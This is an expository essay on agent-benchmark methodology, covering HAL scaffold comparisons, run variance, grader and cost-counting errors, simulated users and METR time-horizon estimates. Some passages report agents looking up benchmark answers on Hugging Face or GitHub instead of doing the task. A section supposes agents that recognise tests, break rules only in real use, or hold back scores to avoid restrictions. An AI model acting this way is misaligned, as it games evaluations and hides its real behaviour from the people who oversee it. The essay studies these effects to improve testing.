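The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), based at Princeton University, runs agents on shared software so that readers can compare their accuracy and cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The results come from 21,730 attempts, which cost about $40,000 in total.

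The best scaffold depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. On two other benchmarks, scaffolds built for the benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

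Cost and accuracy were only loosely related. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times as much as GPT-5 with SeeAct ($171), but their accuracy differed by only two points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the scaffold. The cost ratio may also be wrong, because *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL had counted some costs twice on other benchmarks. If HAL doubled the cost of only one of these two runs, the true ratio would be about 5 if that run was Claude's, or 18 if it was GPT-5's.

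Kapoor and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning effort for the same model. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy" in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning had no effect, we would expect no improvement in at least half of the comparisons. The results show that higher effort did not reliably improve accuracy for these 2025 models, but they do not show that it reduced accuracy.

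A difference between scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three production scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks they could use, a typical repeat run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. On the remaining tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models.

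For some models, scores did differ between scaffolds. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A limit on the length of a single response probably caused the first gap. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. OpenCode failed 33 attempts that ended at the limit. Raising the limit increased its passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, although that difference could still be due to chance.

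A different scaffold raised GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark by about ten points. The average differences here may be smaller because Liu and Han compared three mature products that all worked properly with the benchmark. They cite another study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A large scaffold effect can therefore be a sign of a faulty set-up. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also reports that several scaffolds started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries.

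Scaffolds can differ more in cost than in accuracy. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold Liu and Han tested cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but didn't pass detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was under 10%. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the lighter scaffold isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used more tokens than either of the other two scaffolds.

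### Tools and budgets

Access to a tool can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's own fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded these runs and blocked the network. A test of bug fixing should not allow such downloads, though a test of finding solutions online could.

The scaffold's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. The instructions for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, are to return a blank answer if the agent cannot find the information. One HAL scaffold included instructions to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then lost points for giving an explanation instead of a blank answer. Kapoor and colleagues found this by using a language model to search the records of attempts. In the same analysis, they found that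 agents had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks.

With a time limit, the score depends partly on the speed of the computers that run the model. Liu and Han found that on their own servers, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long as in the other scaffolds, so they generally gave it twice as much time. A limit on steps or tokens avoids this problem, but steps are not equivalent across scaffolds, because one scaffold may combine several actions in a step. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts reached each limit. If only 2% did, a higher limit could hardly change the score, but if 30% did, the score may depend as much on the limit as on the agent.

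### Separating the model from the scaffold

There are too many combinations of models and scaffolds to test them all. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use item response theory to predict results for combinations nobody has tried. They give each model an ability *θ*ₘ, each scaffold an ability *θ*ₛ and each task a difficulty *β*, and calculate the probability of success as

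*P* = σ(*θ*ₘ + *θ*ₛ − *β*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and a task has a difficulty of 1. With a scaffold rated 0.5, the model succeeds 62% of the time, and with one rated −0.5, it succeeds 38% of the time. On an easy task with a difficulty of −2, the same two scaffolds give 97% and 92%. The size of a scaffold effect in percentage points therefore depends on the tasks, even if the scaffold is equally good on all of them.

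The data can separate a model's ability from a scaffold's only if models and scaffolds are tested in overlapping combinations. If a scaffold has been used with only one model, and that model with no other scaffold, any split of their joint ability fits the results equally well.

Ge and colleagues tested the formula on combinations they had left out of the fitting, although the model and the scaffold had each appeared in other combinations. They measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

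| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model, scaffold and task | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| A model fitted to all the data, including the left-out results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The formula assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which Liu and Han's results for OpenCode contradict. It can still predict well because most of its accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. The prediction in the first row of the table uses no information about the agent and already reaches about 0.85. An error of ten points for one pairing of model and scaffold would hardly affect the measure.

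The method is therefore good enough for a first estimate, but not for choosing between two scaffolds a few points apart. For a new combination of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was about as accurate as testing the agent on ten random tasks, and after about 40 tasks it no longer helped. The formula cannot predict results for a model or scaffold missing from the data. Ge and colleagues also warn that it may become less accurate as developers train models together with particular scaffolds.

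### Simulated users

In τ-bench and similar tests, a language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. With simulated customers, agents' scores were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct them. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

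*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why simulated and real users produce different results. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. For example, an agent that never asks for a booking number could do well with a customer who volunteers it but fail with one who doesn't.

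To keep the comparison fair, every agent should be tested with the same simulated user, with the same model and prompt. The winner may still just be the agent that suits this simulator best, and repeating the test with a second simulator would help to check this. A claim about real customers also requires some conversations with people.

### One success in *k*, or *k* successes in *k*

The same agent can get different scores on the same tasks from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness in a model's output.

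This variation determines how many runs a comparison needs. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between two agents' averages over *n* runs each has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same numbers from Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis. Extra runs reduce the error from variation between runs, but they don't make a small set of tasks more representative.

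Repeated runs also make it possible to distinguish two kinds of success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for work that requires consistency, is the probability that all *k* succeed. Both are averages over tasks. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest:

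| | Average success | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁸, or over 99.99% | 0.8⁸, or 17% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A is the better choice if a reliable check can pick out a correct attempt, as when a programmer has a complete set of tests. Agent B is better for a job that the company repeats every day, as long as B can do it. If each customer makes one request, both agents fail 20% of the time, but B always fails on the same tasks, so the company can learn to pass those to a person.

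Evaluators should calculate pass^k separately for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall average success rate to the power *k* would instead give 17% for both agents. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the same formula that Kelly and colleagues used for static questions. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Calculating 0.8⁴ gives 41%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because the 80% is itself an estimate.

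In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA and in a corrected 26-task subset of τ-bench. They measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. Agent A would score 0.36 and agent B would score 1. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so the consistency score is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

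Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two years of new models had brought large gains in accuracy but only small improvements in overall reliability. True consistency may be even lower than the scores suggest, because with only five runs, an agent's results on some tasks can look consistent by chance. Agent A, for example, would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. Some models' success rates also fell noticeably when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, a problem that repeating a test with identical wording would not reveal.

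### When the grader does not run

These calculations assume that the evaluation software graded every attempt. Liu found that it hadn't when HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks, using both a scaffold built for the benchmark and a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks that use the database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are worse at specialised work.

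The gap came from the way conversations ended. The benchmark grades an attempt only after the agent transfers the customer to a person or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose scaffold often sent one closing message and then exited. The simulated customer usually did not reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and the software recorded a failure. Only 51% of this scaffold's attempts reached the grader, compared with 98% for the specialised one.

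Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own grading rule. The general-purpose scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. But most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, some of which the rule passes even if the agent does nothing. On tasks that do require a change, the success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passed attempts at these tasks contained the required change, so the grading error had hidden real successes, but the lenient rule also accounts for much of the tie. The result does not overturn HAL's finding that specialised scaffolds did better on the two other benchmarks.

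Liu found three more errors in HAL and in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench:

- Costs counted twice. HAL's logs recorded some model calls at two levels of the software, and the cost calculation added both. It reported exactly twice the correct usage in 70 of 134 runs and the correct usage in 46. One listed cost of $149.98 should have been $74.99. If every cost had doubled, comparisons would still have been valid, but this error changed the relative cost of different agents.
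- Actions attributed to the wrong party. To grade an attempt, the software carried out the correct actions and compared the results. It saved these actions in the same list as the agent's own. They appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools at all, but the list shows the complete correct solution. Anyone studying how agents work from these records would be studying the grader as well.
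- Regrading with new software. Four τ²-bench files held attempts at telecom tasks in which the agent worked without a simulated user. A newer grader did not recognise this type of agent by its name, so it rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The program gave warnings about individual calls but no error message, and it printed the new scores as if they were normal.

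Even a correct change to a grader can alter a ranking. When τ²-bench's maintainers fixed the grading of its banking tasks, they announced that old and new scores were not comparable. Regrading the old attempts moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to joint fifth. Scores from different grader versions should therefore not be ranked together unless someone has regraded all the attempts and published the changes.

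HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors in their project within five weeks and added warnings, but the archived scores remain unchanged. Liu later corrected a mistake in his own first report, a rule that had missed 73 graded attempts. Both HAL and Liu had published enough data for such errors to be found.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software projects for training or testing AI models and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. The paper also rescored the same agent outputs under different rules. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, changing the definition of a pass lowered the pass rate from 34.2% to 13.3%. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

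Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed, 30 fail and 10 crash because of a server fault. The success rate is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 67% if the evaluator leaves them out. *AGIBenchmark* sensibly counts an attempt as a failure if the agent uses up its budget, but has the evaluator rerun any attempt that an infrastructure fault interrupted. If the 10 crashed attempts still can't be scored, the evaluator reports a lower bound of 60%, which counts them all as failures, and an upper bound of 70%, which counts them all as successes.

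### Whether errors multiply

Caban argues that errors compound across the stages of a test. He assigns a validity between 0 and 1 to each of three components (the tasks, the simulated users and the judgement of results) and proposes that the validity of the whole test cannot exceed their product. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42. He presents this as a heuristic, not a proven theorem.

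The calculation is exactly right when validity means the correlation between an agent's true ability and its score, each stage adds random error unrelated to what came before, and all the relations are linear, because the stages' correlations then multiply. But Caban's values are not correlations. He rates τ-bench's tasks at 0.62 because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. If every agent passed those tasks and the other 62% measured ability perfectly, each score would be 38 + 0.62 × ability. The scores would be too high, but they would correlate perfectly with ability.

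Caban's table also applies a value of 0.62 to τ-bench's retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in only 6% of those tasks, so by Caban's own method the value should be 0.94. He concludes that nobody can currently calculate the third factor for any of the benchmarks he lists. Most of them use a fixed program as the grader, so there is no second judge whose agreement could be measured. The formula therefore doesn't give a total for any of them.

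Caban is right that a consistent grader cannot make up for unrealistic users or faulty tasks. But errors can cancel out, for example when a simulated user is too cooperative and a grader is too strict. Measuring how much each fault changes the score, as Liu did by regrading attempts, is more informative than multiplying general ratings.

### When a model recognises a test

A test result applies to ordinary use only if the agent would behave the same way in both. Some agents recognise benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of doing the task. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the official answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The downloads from GitHub in Liu and Han's study are weaker evidence that an agent recognised a benchmark, because a programmer with a real bug might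 also look for an existing fix.

Blocking the network does not prevent an agent from remembering a task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* reports that the model Kimi-K3 tends to write out from memory what it takes to be the project's original fix, although it later abandons that fix.

These cases show that models can sometimes identify where a task came from, but not whether they behave differently because they think a situation is artificial. Such a difference would matter most for tests of an agent's disposition. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the jobs it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, the tester will see violations in only 2% of the whole test. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

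In a test of ability, an agent that recognises the task may score too high because it knows or looks up the answer. It may also score too low if it holds back, for instance to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring.

To look for such effects, a tester can prepare two versions of each task that differ only in signs of a test, such as placeholder names or an empty inbox. If the agent behaves differently, its results on the artificial version are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. If it behaves the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither. Counting the times an agent writes that it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, since it may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. A test without violations is therefore good evidence about behaviour under test conditions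 and weaker evidence about behaviour in real use.

### What a report must state

Benchmark papers often leave out the information readers need to detect these problems. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known papers on what they disclose about the benchmark version, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failure. The eight papers on agentic benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agentic papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment.

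In this small pilot, one auditor scored each paper once. The papers were the ones that introduced the benchmarks, so the results do not show how well later reports disclose their methods. The scoring was also inconsistent. MBPP, a static programming test, got full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used for training, but SWE-bench got none for similar information. Giving both zero would lower the static average to 0.59. The audit paper also suggests that the scaffold category, which applies only to agents, lowers the agentic average, but its table shows that the average drops to 0.36 without that category.

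Their list of what to disclose is still useful. It includes the date of the run, because a provider can change the model behind a name without notice. It also includes a hash of the software environment, a code calculated from its contents, because a version label can later refer to different software. The table below, which uses an invented agent and results, adds the checks that would have revealed the errors Liu found.

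| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent handles refund and rebooking requests from simulated English-speaking customers |
| Benchmark | Version 2.1, all 100 tasks |
| Model | Exact version, high reasoning effort, default sampling, run on 3–5 November 2026 |
| Scaffold and tools | Name and version, published instructions, six database tools, no web access |
| Environment | Hash of the software image |
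| Budget | 50 steps per attempt; 12 attempts reached the limit and count as failures |
| Simulated user | Model version and published prompt; 60 conversations repeated with people |
| Grader | Version 1.3 for all attempts; correct and empty control submissions graded as expected |
| Attempts | Five per task: 500 started, 490 graded, 10 lost to server faults |
| Score | 343 of 490 graded attempts, or 70%; 95% interval 63% to 77%, calculated over tasks |
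| Bounds | 68.6% if all the lost attempts would have failed, 70.6% if all would have succeeded |
| Consistency | Pass@3 of 83%, pass^3 of 55% |
| Cost | $0.42 per attempt at list prices, with each model call counted once |
| Failures | 81 wrong final states, 54 repeated tool errors, 12 attempts out of budget |
| Records | Full logs, with each action attributed to the agent, the simulated user or the grader |

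A report that compares two agents should also give the difference between their scores on the same tasks and how much each agent's score varies between repeat runs.

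## Expressing performance as the length of task an agent can complete

A benchmark score such as 70% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were, and scores stop being informative once agents can do nearly all the tasks. METR, the evaluation organisation whose data Ord and Zhao analysed, therefore converts scores into a time horizon. This is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Hours are easier to understand than points on an index such as the ECI, but they measure ability well only if the time a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI.

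### From human times to a success curve

The method has five steps, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Collect tasks that a program can grade. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.
2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours.
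3. Run the agent on every task several times, usually six or eight, and mark each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for reward hacking and rescore runs where necessary.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

*S*(*t*) = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is a slope that says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5. Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two lowers the log-odds of success by as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

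A program finds the values of *h* and β that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time.

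This is close to item response theory, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, instead of estimating the difficulty from the agents' results.

### The 80% horizon

Many users need an agent that succeeds more than half the time. The same curve gives the length at which success should be 80%. The formula for *S*(*t*) can be rewritten as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Setting this to 0.8 gives

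(*t*/*h*)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4

and therefore

*t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.8, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 2.1 hours. The constant-failure-rate model would put it at 3.9 hours. The slope matters a great deal, as a comparison of two invented agents with the same 12-hour horizon shows:

| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 88% | 82% |
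| Success on a 24-hour task | 36% | 40% |
| 80% horizon | 2 hours 7 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2.3 minutes | 20 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resembles the agent in the right-hand column. In March, METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing one of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes.

The 99% horizon in the last row is unreliable. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, explains in a note on the method's limitations for METR (2026) that measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

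Even the 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If an agent improves on the hardest tasks, its curve may flatten, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it has become no worse at any task.

### What a horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. A set of short tasks also doesn't count as a long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could solve them in parallel. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

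The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data for 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the curve's predictions correct. Someone who learns which tasks an agent can do may therefore be able to delegate much longer work than the 80% horizon suggests.

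An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day. METR timed people who were new to the material, like a freelancer or a new hire, and an employee who knows the project would usually be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Much real work depends on other people and produces results that a program can't check, and METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks.

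Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work, so a horizon is incomplete unless its domain is named. Kwa reports that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, largely because models perceived images poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### How a new set of tasks changed the estimates

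METR's first suite, version 1.0, had 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January revision, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, a faulty grader or an easy opportunity for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The revision changed some horizons considerably:

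| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time. On the old tasks, this change alone raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes, although such differences are well within the intervals. METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

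Progress looked faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the longest horizon shortened from 165 days to 131, which raises growth from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two versions also aren't independent tests of the trend, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, as Zhao points out.

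The most serious weakness is in the human times. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and the rest had estimates. Across all 228 tasks, 29% lacked a valid measurement, either because METR couldn't obtain one or because too few people succeeded. Much of this is explained by the amount of skilled work required. Timing four people on 31 tasks of 12 hours each would take about 1,500 hours. The missing measurements matter because a strong agent passes nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends mainly on the long ones, where the times are least certain.

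### Four sources of uncertainty

In March 2026, Alexander Barry tested how much METR's choices affect the results, in an analysis for METR. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. METR had just corrected a mistake in the fitting that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too long, and Barry wanted to know what else might matter. His results for this model were as follows (the 80% horizons in the first and third rows are calculated from his other figures):

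| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Make both of the last two changes | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the second row, a better record paradoxically produces a shorter 50% horizon because of the curve's shape. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the curve predicts 99.5% success on one-minute tasks. Real agents occasionally fail such tasks, and each failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the best fit is a flatter curve. The flatter curve predicts lower success on short tasks and higher success on long ones, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours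 that could keep its predictions for long tasks lower.

Barry tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. Reasonable alternatives reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model, one of the simplest methods, best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

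Public tasks make up about 15% of the suite, and a model might have seen them in training. For most models, leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, the horizon dropped by 40%, almost entirely because of five public tasks on optimising machine-learning systems, at which this model is particularly good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He concludes that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

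Errors in the human times are harder to assess. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore easily take 3 hours or 48. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, just as the top scorers on an exam tend to have been lucky. If an agent solves a task that METR lists at 24 hours but really takes 6, the fit overestimates the length of task the agent can complete.

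To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added further random errors to the times, saw how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to a dataset without errors. This suggested that the horizon of Opus 4.6 should be about a third shorter, though he could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A cruder check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks cannot explain the long horizons.

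Barry considers task selection more important than any of these analysis choices. Because of it, the confidence interval often extends by a factor of two in each direction, and it was even wider for Opus 4.6.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption behind the whole method. METR's curve implies that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the relation instead, by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible function *f*:

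log-odds of success = *α* − β*f*(log *t*)

Here *α* is a model's ability, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line. In the main version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can differ from the value *f* predicts.

The line was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat part, the time a person takes is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed, so a model whose ability rises only slightly can move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger gain, although METR's graph shows both as a tenfold increase. Part of the apparent progress of models around the GPT-4 generation may therefore reflect the tasks in the suite.

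This correction matters less for current models. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than the standard curves on all 12 of their measures, but much of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves are nearly the same as the standard ones.

When they rescaled their estimates of ability *α* without converting them into human time, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which are converted into human time, matched less well. METR's numbers may therefore be better estimates of general ability on the suite than of the human time they are meant to represent. This matters little for ranking models or following progress, but it matters more for interpreting a 10-minute horizon as ten minutes of human work.

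Human time predicts difficulty well over METR's suite as a whole, but it may not elsewhere. It predicted AI success poorly in a test of video understanding and in a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, both cited by Nguyen and Fithian. Kwa mentions a similar puzzle in SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

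Before calculating horizons for another field, an evaluator should plot each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans. If difficulty doesn't change with human time, a horizon has little meaning, and the evaluator should report success rates or look for a better predictor of difficulty. If the slope varies, equal increases in the horizon represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian list three further conditions that their plots do not test: the tasks must represent the real work, a single ability for each AI and a single difficulty for each task must describe the results adequately, and human times must measure the same thing across tasks.

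*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. The logistic curve and an alternative based on exponential decay gave similar model rankings and similar horizons. The paper treats the horizons as summaries specific to that benchmark and does not claim that either curve describes how models solve problems.

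### Why the trend is more certain than the horizons

Errors in human completion times can make every horizon wrong and still leave the rate of progress almost unaffected. Suppose METR's contractors take twice as long on every task as the engineers a reader has in mind. Every horizon is then twice as long as it should be. A horizon that grew from 2 hours to 8 would, after correction, have grown from 1 hour to 4, which is still two doublings over the same period.

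A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this argument with METR's data. METR treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler instead included the uncertainty that comes from having few attempts, failed attempts and estimated times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable:

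- Their confidence intervals became 14% wider.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.

The last result and Barry's correction for noise move the horizons in opposite directions. METR ignores failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone works on a task for ten hours without finishing, that is some evidence that it takes longer than ten hours. Applying only one correction and calling the result the true horizon would be misleading.

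An error of a factor of 2.3 corresponds to 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days it would change the forecast date at which models reach any given horizon by only about five months.

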